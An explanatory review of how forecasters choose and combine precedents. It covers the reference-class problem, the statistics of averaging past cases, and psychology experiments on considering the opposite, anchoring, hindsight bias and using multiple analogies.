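Every target belongs to many classes, whose averages can be very different. This is the *reference-class problem*. *The outside view* cites figures from Bent Flyvbjerg, who collects data on large building projects. Costs typically exceeded forecasts by 44% for railways, 33% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. The planner of a road bridge budgeted at $100 million could expect to pay $120 million or $133 million, depending on whether the project is classed as a road or a bridge.

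The disagreement isn't serious here, since both classes show that the budget is too low and using either would probably improve it. The North Korean question is harder. Two forecasters looked at past tests and reached opposite conclusions. One noted that North Korea had not launched a medium-range missile since 2017. The other pointed out that it had tested a short-range missile and rockets just the month before, and concluded that it would probably test again.

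The most obvious class isn't always the best one. Lovallo and Kahneman imagine a manager who wants to build a plant for making olefins, a group of industrial chemicals, with a new processing technology. If new technology is what usually causes delays, the manager would do better to look at chemical plants of any kind that were the first to use a new process than at other olefin plants, the natural choice. Someone using a class still has to ask why past cases turned out as they did, the same causal question that Carroll and Sørensen ask about a single precedent, but has to ask it earlier, when deciding which cases belong.

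Lovallo and Kahneman advise choosing a class of past cases that is large enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the target. These aims conflict because each added condition, such as the same technology, country or plant size, makes the cases more similar but leaves fewer of them. With enough conditions, only one precedent is left.

Some critics think the problem makes the outside view unreliable in unfamiliar territory. *Model Combination and Adjustment* quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who complains that everyone who uses the outside view seems to choose a different class and get a different answer. The article calls this "reference class tennis". In *The Outside View's Domain*, an imaginary dialogue with Plato, the other speaker argues that Kahneman generalised over cases almost as alike as different flips of the same coin, and objects to using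 the same reasoning for processes that work in entirely different ways.

In reply to Yudkowsky's complaint, the economist Robin Hanson said he had never claimed there was one true analogy. He preferred to rely on categories and measures of similarity that people had already tested. That is a reasonable standard, and it suits films and railways better than events with few obvious predecessors. Plato also answers in the dialogue that anyone who dislikes what a class implies can always find a reason why their own case is special. The students who missed their own forecasts did something like this. Compared with those who finished on time, they gave reasons that they thought were more temporary and more specific to the task.

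A forecaster who can't decide between two classes of past cases can make an estimate from each. If the estimates are similar, the choice of class hardly matters. If they are very different, the past cases don't settle the question, and the forecaster should be less confident than either class alone would suggest.

### When more cases help, and when they don't

Adding cases improves a forecast when their errors are at least partly independent, so that some are too high and others too low. Suppose the share of drivers who take up a subsidy varies between schemes with a standard deviation (a common measure of spread) of 20 percentage points. A new scheme will typically differ from the average by about 20 points, and so will a past scheme picked at random, so the typical gap between them is √(20² + 20²), or about 28 points. Averaging *n* past schemes reduces only the second term, giving √(20²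 + 20²/*n*), which stays above 20 points however many schemes are added.

The last column of the table adds an error shared by all the past schemes. In this scenario, they all ran when drivers had more money to spend, which made take-up 15 points higher than it would be now.

| Past schemes averaged | Typical error | Typical error if all are 15 points too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.3 points | 32.0 points |
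| 2 | 24.5 | 28.7 |
| 5 | 21.9 | 26.6 |
| 20 | 20.5 | 25.4 |
| Unlimited | 20.0 | 25.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first five schemes. Even an unlimited number would reduce the typical error by only 29%, because averaging past schemes can't predict how the new one will be unusual. McKinsey Quarterly claims that using the correct reference class can cut estimation errors by 70%. Replacing one randomly chosen precedent with many couldn't produce a gain that large. Most of it would have to come from correcting a bias, such as a studio's habit of choosing a hit as its one comparison, or from finding a class whose cases are much more alike. It's also easier to identify the "correct" class once the outcome is known.

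A larger class is more useful for judging how confident to be. Suppose someone uses the lowest and highest of *n* past outcomes as a range for the next one. If the new case is no different in kind from the old ones, each of the *n* + 1 cases is equally likely to have the highest outcome, and equally likely to have the lowest. The new outcome therefore has an (n − 1)/(n + 1) chance of falling inside the range. That chance is about 33% with two precedents and 50% with three, and it reaches 90% only with 19. Someone who treats two or three precedents as the limits of what could happen will be badly overconfident, even if the precedents are good ones.

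A class already contains this information if the forecaster keeps the whole spread instead of just the average. In Lovallo and Kahneman's film example, the films earned $40 million on average, but 10% earned less than $2 million and 5% earned more than $120 million. If a new film is like the others, there is an 85% chance that it will earn between those two amounts. A studio deciding how much to borrow needs to know that the range is this wide.

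None of this protects against an error that all the cases share. In the table, the 15 extra points remain however many schemes the forecaster adds. The forecaster can't detect the error by comparing the past schemes, because they agree with each other as closely as they would without it. The only way to find it is to look for a cause that the precedents share and the target lacks, and then to add cases from a different period or country.

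A shared error can also come from the person who picks the cases. According to McKinsey Quarterly, in 2004 the former US special-forces officer Kalev Sepp compiled a class of 53 counterinsurgency wars resembling the one in Iraq, with their strategies and outcomes, in little more than 36 hours. He and his colleagues then used it to inform decisions about strategy. A class can therefore be quick to build, and 53 wars are far better than one favourite. But if Sepp had tended to remember wars that supported a particular strategy, all 53 would have reflected that bias. Someone who builds a class can reduce this risk by writing down the selection criterion before looking up any outcomes, and then including every case that meets it. A second person can also build a class without seeing the first.

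## Does arguing for the opposite outcome reduce overconfidence?

A forecaster who has collected several precedents may have picked ones that all support the same view. *Consider the opposite* addresses this problem by having people argue against their own view, which requires no further cases.

Koriat and colleagues measured how a version of this affected calibration. Most later researchers instead measured *bias*, or how far people's answers shift because of irrelevant information, such as an arbitrary number or a story they know to be hypothetical. Reducing this bias doesn't necessarily make people more accurate or better calibrated.

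### Listing every reason for and against

Koriat and colleagues gave 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For the first ten questions that counted, people chose an answer and stated the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. For the next ten, they first had to write down every reason they could find for and against each answer and rate the strength of each reason. This took about three minutes per question. Five people left out probabilities or misused the scale, so the results cover 68.

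| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average stated probability | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Overconfidence fell by more than two-thirds, and Koriat and colleagues describe the resulting calibration as among the best they had ever seen. Only 2.3 points of the drop came from people becoming less confident, and the other 4 came from their getting more answers right. If accuracy had stayed the same, overconfidence would have fallen only to 6.8 points.

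The rise in correct answers was small enough to be due to chance, but the fall in confidence probably wasn't. So listing reasons seems to make people slightly less confident, and it may also help them choose better answers.

Everyone answered the plain questions first, so practice could have produced the improvement. Koriat and colleagues checked this in a second experiment and found no trend from one set of questions to the next. They also compared their result with a training course in which 12 people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and learned after each session how well calibrated they were. The training cut overconfidence from 6.3 points to 2.0, but the benefit didn't carry over to questions with different content. Listing reasons achieved about as much without any feedback.

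### One contrary reason

The second experiment tested which reasons matter. Each of 200 people answered 30 questions normally. For another 30, they chose an answer and wrote down reasons before stating a probability. One group wrote a reason supporting their answer, another wrote a reason against it, and a third wrote one of each. The calibration score in the table is the calibration part of the Brier score, so lower is better.

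| Reasons written | People | Overconfidence (points) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supporting | 66 | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One contrary | 55 | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 68 | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Writing a supporting reason changed almost nothing, presumably because people already had one in mind. The lack of change also makes it unlikely that extra effort explains the first experiment's results. Writing a contrary reason significantly improved the calibration score, but the fall in overconfidence from 7.4 to 5.2 points could easily have been due to chance.

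For people who wrote one reason of each kind, calibration improved by 0.006, which wasn't significant. The contrary group improved by the same amount, so the experiment doesn't show that a contrary reason works better alone than beside a supporting one. Stronger evidence against writing both kinds of reason comes from another 44 people, who wrote a reason for each answer *before* choosing between them. Koriat and colleagues found that their calibration didn't improve at all.

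The reasons people wrote down suggest why. In the group that gave one reason of each kind, the contrary reason often just qualified the supporting one. For example, someone might choose ancient Rome because they remember a painting of Sabine women, then write that they aren't certain about the painting. That casts a little doubt on the first reason but adds no new evidence.

Neustadt and May's two lists could have the same weakness. An official who has listed "both are deep-water ports" as a likeness may add "one is slightly deeper" as a difference and feel that they have tested the comparison fairly. Koriat and colleagues' first experiment also used a balanced format, and it worked, but people had to write down all the reasons they could find. A long search for differences may therefore help where a token one doesn't. Someone who already favours a precedent might do better still to list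 only the differences that could change the outcome. Koriat and colleagues didn't test either idea on precedents.

Finding a contrary reason is also hard. In the contrary group, 11 of the 66 people (one in six) wrote only or mostly supporting reasons, even though they were asked to argue against their own answers. Koriat and colleagues left them out of the main analysis, but the improvement in calibration was still significant with them included.

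Strong objections also seem to have lowered confidence no more than weak ones. In the first experiment, people's confidence in an answer correlated 0.66 with the strength of their first reason for it, but about zero with the strength of their first reason against it. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to write objections makes people less confident in general, while they still judge each answer by what supports it. A general drop in confidence helps people who are a few points overconfident. It would help much less with the policy experts in Nikolopoulos and colleagues' test, whose 90% ranges contained the truth only 38% of the time, and it would harm a forecaster who was already well calibrated.

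### Telling people to be fair

In two experiments, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared asking people to consider the opposite with the simpler approach of warning them about bias. One experiment examined how people take in new evidence on a social issue when they already have an opinion, and the other examined how they test a first impression of someone's personality. In both, Lord and colleagues expected people to be biased because they fail to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs.

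According to Hirt and Markman's summary of the results, warning people about bias and telling them to be unbiased made no difference. Their judgements became less biased only when they were explicitly told to consider alternatives. This may be because people who read evidence selectively believe they are already being fair, so they need a specific task, such as considering the opposite, to make them do anything differently.

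Koriat and colleagues cite similar findings on *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think after an event that it was bound to happen. Urging people to work harder or warning them about the bias didn't reduce it, but asking them to write how they would have explained the opposite outcome reduced it a great deal.

People who have to answer for a judgement may look for objections without being asked. Hirt and Markman describe a 1995 experiment by Schuette and Fazio, who told people that their judgements would be compared with an expert panel's and that they would have to justify them to others. These people didn't read the evidence in a biased way, although nobody had told them to consider the opposite. Anyone who runs a forecasting exercise can make people answer for their judgements and also ask them to consider the opposite.

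### Mechanics, dealers and an old Opel

A precedent can bias a forecast just by supplying a number that the forecaster starts from and doesn't adjust enough. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, and it is hard to prevent. Wilson and colleagues found in 1996 that neither offering a prize for the best estimate nor warning people which way the number would shift their estimates reduced the effect.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested counterarguments on 60 car mechanics and dealers in Germany, most of whom had worked in the business for more than ten years. An experimenter drove up in a dented ten-year-old Opel Kadett and asked whether the dent was worth repairing. He mentioned to some of the experts that he thought the car should sell for 2,800 marks, and to others that it should sell for 5,000. He asked half of the experts for their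 valuation straight away. He told the rest that a friend thought the 2,800 price was too low or the 5,000 price too high, and asked them for arguments against his price before they gave their valuation.

| Price the experimenter mentioned | Average valuation, no counterarguments | Average valuation after counterarguments |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
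| **Difference** | **1,043** | **347** |

A stranger's guess therefore shifted experts' valuations by more than 1,000 marks, even with the car in front of them. Arguing against the guess removed two-thirds of the effect. With 15 experts in each group, the size of that reduction is uncertain, and the result is only just statistically significant (p < 0.04). The experts may also have been polite to a possible customer, and felt free to disagree once he mentioned a sceptical friend. But politeness doesn't easily explain why the low guess lost influence too, because an expert is unlikely to offend an owner by valuing his car at more than he expected.

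It is less clear whether the valuations became more accurate. An independent expert had estimated that a dealer would pay 3,300 marks for the car and sell it for 4,500. Counterarguments moved both group averages closer to 3,300. Measured against 4,500, they moved the low group's average closer but the high group's further away, making the valuations slightly less accurate overall. The two groups agreed more with each other, which means that anchoring decreased but not necessarily that accuracy improved.

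A second study suggests that arguing for or against an outcome moves people's estimates in that direction. Mussweiler and colleagues asked 31 students how likely it was that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election, and that Oskar Lafontaine would be nominated as a candidate. The students first compared each probability with 20% or 80%, which they were told came from something like a wheel of fortune. Some then listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it wouldn't, and some listed none.

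Arguments for the event raised the estimates and arguments against it lowered them, whichever number the students had seen. Listing arguments did not significantly change the effect of the number. Arguing against a high figure therefore lowers people's estimates, but this offsets the anchor's effect only because the two happen to be opposed. If the figure was about right, arguing against it makes the estimate worse. Mussweiler and colleagues warn in a note that people may correct for an influence that doesn't exist.

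This matters for precedents because, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, a precedent usually contains some information. If a similar subsidy reached 60% of drivers, a forecaster should move towards 60%. Listing only reasons why the new subsidy will do worse could easily push the forecast too low. Asking separately for reasons why it might do worse and why it might do better would be safer for the forecast itself, though Koriat and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that balanced arguments do much to reduce overconfidence.

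### Any plausible alternative

Explaining how something could happen makes it seem more likely, even to people who know that the explanation is hypothetical. Hirt and Markman cite a 1977 experiment in which people read the case history of a psychiatric patient and explained why the patient might later have committed suicide, or given money to the Peace Corps. Afterward, they thought the event they had explained was more likely. A precedent may have a similar effect, because it already includes an explanation of how one outcome happened.

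Earlier researchers had found that explaining the opposite outcome as well removes this bias. Hirt and Markman wanted to know whether the second outcome had to be the opposite one, and why a second explanation works at all. They considered three accounts:

- People *split the difference* between the two outcomes they have explained.
- People become *confused* and retreat to the middle of the scale.
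- People realise that the event is less predictable than they thought, and start to *simulate* further outcomes that nobody asked them about.

When an event has only two possible outcomes, all three accounts predict much the same answer, so Hirt and Markman used questions with more than two.

In their first study, 307 students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, and then judged how taking risks was related to success in the job. Some students explained why one possible relationship (positive, negative or none) might hold, and others explained two of these. Students who explained only a positive relationship estimated a correlation of 0.65, and those who explained only a negative one estimated −0.17. The average estimate was between 0.26 and 0.33 for each pair of explanations, and 0.32 for students who explained nothing.

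If students had split the difference, those who explained "negative" and "none" should have given lower estimates than those who explained "positive" and "none", but they didn't. If they had been confused, they should have chosen the middle of the scale, which stood for no relationship, but they chose a moderately positive relationship and hedged no more than other students when they wrote down their reasons. They also mentioned more possible relationships than students who had explained only one, and were as likely to mention one they hadn't explained as one they had, which fits the third account.

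However, the students were still inaccurate. Hirt and Markman had balanced the firefighters' answers so that the material showed no relationship, but the students apparently already believed in a positive one. The second explanation removed the bias that the first had created without changing that belief. So a second story can undo the effect of the first, but the study doesn't show that people who consider two stories do better than people who consider none.

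In Hirt and Markman's second study, 548 students forecast a coming match between two invented school football teams. Some students first explained two wins by the *same* team, one narrow and one convincing. Both these students and those who had explained only a convincing win remembered a larger share of facts that favoured the team than students who had explained nothing. But the forecasts of students who had explained two wins did not favour the team significantly more than those of students who had explained nothing. So the second explanation didn't work by making people remember the evidence in a more balanced way.

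Two precedents with the same outcome may not be as good as two with different outcomes. Hirt and Markman told the second group of students to imagine a *different* result, which may have been enough to remind them that the match was still undecided. Someone who finds two precedents that both ended in war gets no such reminder.

### Baseball forecasts

The third study is the closest to real forecasting. In early summer 1993, 115 baseball fans read about the seven teams competing in one division of the National League. Most of them explained how the Montreal Expos could finish first, and some of those went on to explain how another team could win instead. All 115 estimated the Expos' chances. Confidence in their predictions about the Expos is on a scale up to 13.

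| Teams explained | Chance that the Expos win | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 8.1 |
| Expos | 69% | 9.5 |
| Expos, then St. Louis Cardinals | 45% | 7.8 |
| Expos, then Chicago Cubs | 51% | 8.0 |
| Expos, then a team of their choice | 45% | 7.5 |
| Expos, then Florida Marlins | 64% | 9.2 |

Explaining the Expos' victory added 23 points to their chances. Explaining a win by another plausible team took nearly all of that away again.

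The fans also ranked all seven teams, and these rankings are the best evidence for simulation. People who had explained a win by the Cardinals or the Cubs did not rank that team noticeably higher than anyone else did. They did rank the Philadelphia Phillies higher, at about second place on average, compared with third among people who had explained only the Expos. Thinking through how one rival could win seems to have reminded people of a stronger rival, since the Phillies were leading the division at the time and went on to win it.

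Stated confidence fell in the baseball study but not in the first study. Hirt and Markman attribute this difference to the questions they asked. In the first study, they asked people how confident they were in their own estimate, whatever it was. Someone who has considered several possibilities and settled on a moderate estimate can be quite sure of it. In the baseball study, they asked how confident people were in the outcome they had first explained, and a good rival explanation made people doubt that outcome. A forecaster who considers a second precedent should likewise become less sure that events will follow the first one, but may feel just as sure of the revised forecast.

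These results don't measure calibration, because they cover only one division race. Since the Expos didn't win, a forecast of 69% has a Brier score of 0.48 and one of 45% has a score of 0.20, but any method can score well on a single outcome. The rankings suggest that even the lower forecasts were too high. Fans who had explained how a second plausible team could win ranked the Expos about third on average, yet still gave them a 45% to 51% chance of winning. Someone who ranks a team third can't consistently give it more than a 33% chance. Averages from different people don't have to be consistent in this way, but the gap is large. Explaining a second team's win apparently only returned people to their ordinary level of overconfidence.

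Even so, this is the closest psychological support for using several precedents. Adding a precedent that ended differently requires a forecaster to work out how a second outcome could happen, and the baseball study suggests this might bring a third outcome to mind. Hirt and Markman also cite a 1994 study by Derek Koehler in which people who had to come up with their own hypotheses were less overconfident than people who judged one they were given. That favours asking forecasters to find precedents themselves instead of handing them one.

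These experiments still differ greatly from the use of precedents. The researchers had told the fans to imagine an Expos victory, and the fans, who had no stake in it, were willing to imagine another a few minutes later. Officials who have chosen a precedent themselves and defended it in meetings may be much less willing to consider an alternative.

### Weak alternatives

Explaining a win by the Florida Marlins hardly helped. The Marlins were in their first season, and the fans ranked them last by a wide margin. People can easily dismiss a weak alternative, and doing so may make them feel they have tested their first view.

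Hirt, Kardes and Markman (2004), in *Activating a mental simulation mind-set through generation of alternatives*, repeated the experiment with basketball and found that explaining an alternative outcome can backfire. Students explained how the Portland Trail Blazers could win their division. If they then explained a win by the Los Angeles Lakers, a consistently strong team, their estimate of Portland's chances fell to about the level of students who had explained nothing. If they instead explained a win by the very weak Los Angeles Clippers, their estimate rose above that of students who had explained only a Portland win.

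A forecaster who compares a favourite precedent with an obviously bad one could therefore end up surer than before. An adviser who wants a particular decision can exploit this deliberately, presenting the preferred precedent beside two weak ones to appear to have considered the alternatives. One safeguard is to let someone who doubts the favourite choose its rival. The fans who chose the second team themselves did as well as those who explained the Cardinals, but most of them sensibly picked the Cubs or the Phillies, and they had no reason to protect the Expos.

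### Asking for too many

Looking for more alternatives can also backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) studied this effect on hindsight bias in *When Debiasing Backfires*. Hindsight bias matters here because a precedent whose outcome seems inevitable will look like a more reliable guide than it is.

Students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some read that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had. They then listed either two or ten ways the war could have ended differently, and judged how likely each side had been to win. A control group didn't learn the outcome. The first experiment had 56 students and the second had 79.

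| | Chance given to the reported winner, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Not told who won | 45% | 48% |
| Told, listed nothing | (no such group) | 58% |
| Told, asked for two alternatives | 55% | 54% |
| Told, asked for ten alternatives | 76% | 68% |

(In the first experiment, Sanna and colleagues asked those who knew the outcome about the *losing* side's chances, so the figures for them are 100% minus the answers.)

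Students asked to list ten alternatives rated the reported outcome as more likely than the other groups did. In the second experiment they gave it a 68% chance, 10 percentage points more than students who had listed nothing. They listed about seven alternatives on average in the first experiment and nine in the second, and those in the second found the task hard. Sanna and colleagues think people take this difficulty as a sign that there probably aren't many other ways the war could have ended. Sanna and Schwarz (2003), in *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, found the same effect when they asked for 12 alternatives to the result of a football game or the 2000 presidential election, but not when people attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge.

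Asking for only two alternatives didn't clearly work either. It lowered the average from 58% to 54%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Hirt and colleagues later described this as a significant reduction in hindsight bias, but Sanna and colleagues state that it wasn't significant. They found that students who listed two alternatives didn't differ significantly from the control group. That result is weak, because each group had only about 20 students and the average for those who listed two alternatives lay roughly halfway between the control group's and that of students who had listed nothing.

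The backfire is compatible with Koriat and colleagues' finding that people became better calibrated when they listed *all* the reasons they could think of, because that study set no target. People gave about three reasons per question and could stop there. Green and Armstrong's method also asks experts for as many precedents as they can think of, without a quota, and most list only one or two. If an administrator demanded ten, the difficulty of finding them might persuade experts that their first precedent had no real rivals. This would matter less if a fixed rule produced the forecast, because how hard the search felt would not affect the result.

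### Who responds to the instruction?

Hirt and colleagues also measured how much their 228 basketball fans liked order and predictability and disliked ambiguity, a trait psychologists call *need for structure*. Explaining a Lakers win strongly affected fans with a low need for structure, who afterwards gave Portland even lower chances than similar fans who had explained nothing. It hardly affected fans with a high need for structure, who also tended to be more confident in general. If this holds more widely, the instruction to consider the opposite helps least with the people who are most likely to stop looking after finding one precedent.

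For their second task, some of the fans instead named either two or eight rivals to the favourite in professional football, or to the television comedy *M\*A\*S\*H* in a contest for the best sitcom. Among fans with a low need for structure, those who had named two gave Portland lower chances than those who had named eight. Hirt and colleagues conclude that an easy search for alternatives puts people in a frame of mind that carries over to unrelated forecasts. But they report only the comparison between two rivals and eight, which can't show whether naming two made people more open-minded or naming eight made them less so.

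The effect of a long list also depended on the person. When forecasting the football or sitcom contest itself, fans with a high need for structure gave the favourite *lower* chances after naming eight rivals than after naming two. They seem to have counted the rivals instead of noticing how hard it was to think of them. So there is no single best number of alternatives to ask for, though asking for a few plausible ones looks safer than asking for a long list.

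Hirt and Markman were two of the three researchers who repeated the baseball result with basketball, and Sanna and Schwarz also took part in the later experiments on backfiring. A team repeating its own finding is some evidence that it wasn't a fluke, but a replication by researchers with no stake in the theory would be stronger evidence. Several of the key comparisons also rest on groups of 15 to 20 people. Only large observed effects reach statistical significance in groups that small, so the true effects are probably smaller than the reported ones.

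### Averaging a first guess with a contrary second one

In all these experiments, people had to work their doubts into a single judgement. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, proposed a more mechanical method called *dialectical bootstrapping*. Someone makes an estimate, supposes it is wrong, asks which of the assumptions behind it might be mistaken, and makes a second estimate from different assumptions. The final answer is the average of the two estimates.

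Averaging two estimates can help even when the second is worse than the first. Suppose an event happened in 1800 and somebody's first guess is 1760, 40 years too early. A second guess of 1850 is 50 years too late, but the average is 1805. The average beats the first guess whenever the second falls between 1760 and 1920. More generally, averaging helps if the second guess is closer than the first, or if it misses in the other direction by less than three times as much. Questioning one's assumptions is supposed to make misses in the other direction more common.

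MindBlog's *How to enhance the wisdom of one* (2009) describes the test, in which 101 students at the University of Basel estimated the dates of 40 historical events. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the average of the two guesses was 4.1% more accurate than the first guess for students who followed the method, and 72% of them benefited. The gain was 0.3% for students who simply guessed twice. The method takes very little effort, but a 4.1% gain is small and would reduce an error of 50 years to about 48.

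Even this gain is disputed. White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying accuracy improvement in sets of pooled judgments*, argued that it depends on how accuracy is measured. People who guess twice without special instructions more often repeat their first answer, and averaging two identical guesses changes nothing. On measures that don't depend on how often people repeat themselves, the difference between them and people given special instructions disappeared. People may also have some idea of when they can't improve on a first guess, and making them change it then does no good.

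In their reply, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) cite eight publications, including White and Antonakis's, as evidence that averaging several estimates by the same person improves accuracy. The disagreement is therefore about whether a deliberately contrary second estimate improves accuracy more than an ordinary second estimate does. The gain is small and the result changes with the measure used, so the contrary estimate can't be relied on to help.

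The same arithmetic applies to precedents. If the closest precedent suggests that 60% of drivers will take up a subsidy and a contrasting one suggests 30%, their average of 45% is more accurate than the first figure if actual take-up is below 52.5%, and less accurate if it is above. Averaging two precedents therefore helps when the first is too extreme, as it often is when people tend to choose striking successes or failures.

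People also have to average their two estimates. Herzog and Hertwig (2014), in *Think Twice and Then*, point out that people may try to pick the better estimate instead, and that it is unclear when they combine the two without being told to. Someone who already prefers the first estimate will usually pick that one, so a forecaster who wants to use the method should decide to average before making the second. The average doesn't come with a level of confidence, and the Basel figures measure only accuracy, so neither shows how confident anyone should be in the result.

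## Does setting a rival analogy beside the first correct its errors?

An analogy usually comes with an explanation, such as why drivers took up a subsidy. A forecaster can't average two explanations the way they can average take-up rates of 60% and 30%, but a second analogy may contradict the first one's explanation exactly where it is wrong. The best evidence on whether this corrects errors comes from research on how people learn science and solve puzzles, because researchers there know the right answers and can trace mistakes to the analogies that caused them.

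### Water and crowds

Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, studied how beginners think about electric circuits. Some imagine water flowing through pipes, with a battery as a reservoir or pump and a resistor, which impedes the current, as a narrow stretch of pipe. Others imagine a crowd hurrying along a corridor, with resistors as gates.

The test questions were about how the current in a circuit with one battery and one resistor changes when a second battery or a second resistor is added, either in series (one after the other) or in parallel (side by side).

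| Change to the circuit | Current | Picturing water | Picturing a crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two batteries in series | Doubles | One reservoir on top of another doubles the height of the water, and so the pressure | No clear counterpart, but more push suggests more flow |
| Two batteries in parallel | Stays the same | Reservoirs side by side leave the height unchanged | No clear counterpart |
| Two resistors in series | Halves | Two narrow stretches slow the water | Everyone has to get through two gates |
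| Two resistors in parallel | Doubles | Looks like two obstacles, so people expect less flow | Two gates side by side let twice as many people through |

Beginners tend to assume that more batteries mean more current and more resistors mean less. That works in series and fails in parallel, so the parallel circuits show whether an analogy helps. Water should help with parallel batteries, and crowds with parallel resistors. (Two narrow pipes side by side do carry more water than one, so the water analogy isn't wrong about resistors. People just tend to think of them as obstacles.)

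In the first experiment, 36 students answered the questions and then said how they had pictured electricity. Seven had consistently pictured water and understood how reservoirs behave, and eight had consistently pictured moving objects. The water group did better on battery questions than on resistor questions, and the moving-objects group did the reverse. Gentner and Gentner report this difference as statistically significant, although their test statistic gives a p-value of about 0.053, just above the usual cut-off. Because the students described their pictures after answering, some may have chosen one that suited their answers.

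The study doesn't report results for the students who switched between analogies, which would be the most useful evidence about holding two analogies at once.

In the second experiment, Gentner and Gentner taught each of 18 people one analogy for electric current, using either a reservoir, a pump, or a crowd of mice urged on by a loudspeaker. In the mouse group, 93% of answers put the current with two parallel resistors at or above the current with one, compared with 63% in the two water groups. But this measure counts "the same" as a good answer, even though the current doubles. On a task that accepted only "more", the mouse group scored 71%, the pump group 50% and the reservoir group 40%, but chance could easily produce these differences.

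The reservoir group did no better than the others on parallel batteries, probably because they didn't understand reservoirs. They scored only 35% on similar questions about water. A second analogy can't correct an error if the person using it also misunderstands the second case.

In one interview, a second analogy did correct the first. Someone who pictured water said that parallel resistors would reduce the current. The experimenter suggested picturing a crowd, and the person soon worked out that two gates would let twice as many people through. But the experimenter knew which analogy would give the right answer. Someone working alone would have got "less current" from one analogy and "more current" from the other. They would have known that at least one analogy was misleading and which question to look into, but not which answer was right.

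### Correcting one fault at a time

*Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* (Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues, 1988) describes similar problems among medical students, whose errors lasted long after an introductory analogy had served its purpose. One analogy compares blood vessels with household pipes. It explains how a narrow vessel resists the flow of blood, but household pipes are rigid and blood vessels stretch. The students knew this, but they still thought of stretching only as a way to make a vessel wider or narrower, which is how it would matter in plumbing, and missed its other effects on blood flow.

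Listing likenesses and differences may not prevent this mistake. A student could have written "blood vessels stretch" under differences and still have made it. Spiro and colleagues found that such errors occur even when teachers and textbooks explain an analogy's limits. They therefore propose adding analogies, each chosen to correct a particular fault in an earlier one.

Their main example is muscle. A muscle fibre contains tiny arms that repeatedly grip neighbouring strands and pull them towards the middle, which shortens the fibre. Teachers often compare the arms to a rowing crew. The comparison shows what the arms look like and how they move, but it also wrongly suggests that they all pull at once.

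| Analogy | What it adds or corrects | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rowing crew | Many small arms move back and forth | Which way the parts of the muscle move, and that the arms don't pull in unison |
| Two crews facing each other in one boat | The arms pull towards the middle | The arms grip something, while oars slip through water |
| Turnbuckle, a threaded sleeve that draws two rods together | The pull acts on something attached, and shortening has a limit | The separate arms, and what limits stretching |
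| Chinese finger trap | The fibre gets thinner as it stretches, and can stretch only so far | What produces the force |
| Galley where someone calls out which rowers should row | Only some of the arms pull at any moment | Where the arms get their energy |

Most of the earlier analogies remain useful, because no later one covers everything. Spiro and colleagues suggest that students overlay the pictures in their minds and bring forward whichever suits the question. The turnbuckle helps them think about a muscle near its shortest length, and the finger trap about one near its longest.

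Sometimes a new analogy should replace the old one. Heart failure enlarges the heart, and the main problem lies in the processes that activate and energise the muscle. Medical students often compare a failing heart with an overstretched balloon and wrongly conclude that stretching made it fail. Spiro and colleagues suggest comparing it with a dying car battery instead. A battery looks less like an enlarged heart than a balloon does, but it is a better analogy for the cause of the failure.

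The evidence for this remedy is thin. Spiro and colleagues draw their examples of students' errors from their other studies, which they cite without giving numbers. They had not finished formal tests of the overlaid pictures, and relied on informal use and on asking readers to notice how the pictures had helped them.

The approach also requires someone who already understands muscle, such as a teacher who can see that the rowing crew gives the wrong idea about timing and choose a galley to correct it. A forecaster doesn't yet know where a precedent will mislead, so they can only choose a second one to test a point that seems doubtful.

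### What two cases have in common

Comparing two cases can also help people notice a structure that they would miss in either case alone. The standard experiment uses a puzzle about a doctor who has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to do this would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once.

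Before seeing the puzzle, people read about a general who can't send his whole army down one road to a fortress, so he sends small groups down several roads. According to Holyoak, in *Analogy*, about 10% of students solve the puzzle without the story, about 20% solve it after reading the story, and about 75% solve it when the experimenter also hints that a story might help. So most people can use the story but don't think to do so unprompted.

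Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, tested whether a second story would help students solve the puzzle. In the second story, a fire chief puts out a blaze by having a circle of people throw buckets of water at the same time. Students who read both stories and described what they had in common solved the puzzle more often than students who read only one matching story. Those who described the shared solution more fully were also more likely to solve it.

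That experiment didn't separate the effect of reading two stories from the effect of comparing them. To separate the two, Catrambone and Holyoak randomly divided 77 students into four groups in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer* (1989).

| What the students read and did | Solved before the hint | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|
| Two matching stories, compared | 47% | 68% |
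| Two matching stories, not compared | 16% | 74% |
| One matching and one unrelated story, compared | 16% | 53% |
| One matching and one unrelated story, not compared | 25% | 30% |

Before the hint, a second matching story helped only the students who compared it with the first. The groups were small, so the difference between 47% and 16% was nine students against three. After the hint, students who hadn't compared the stories did as well as those who had. Comparing therefore seems to help people notice that a past case is relevant, and to matter less once someone has told them.

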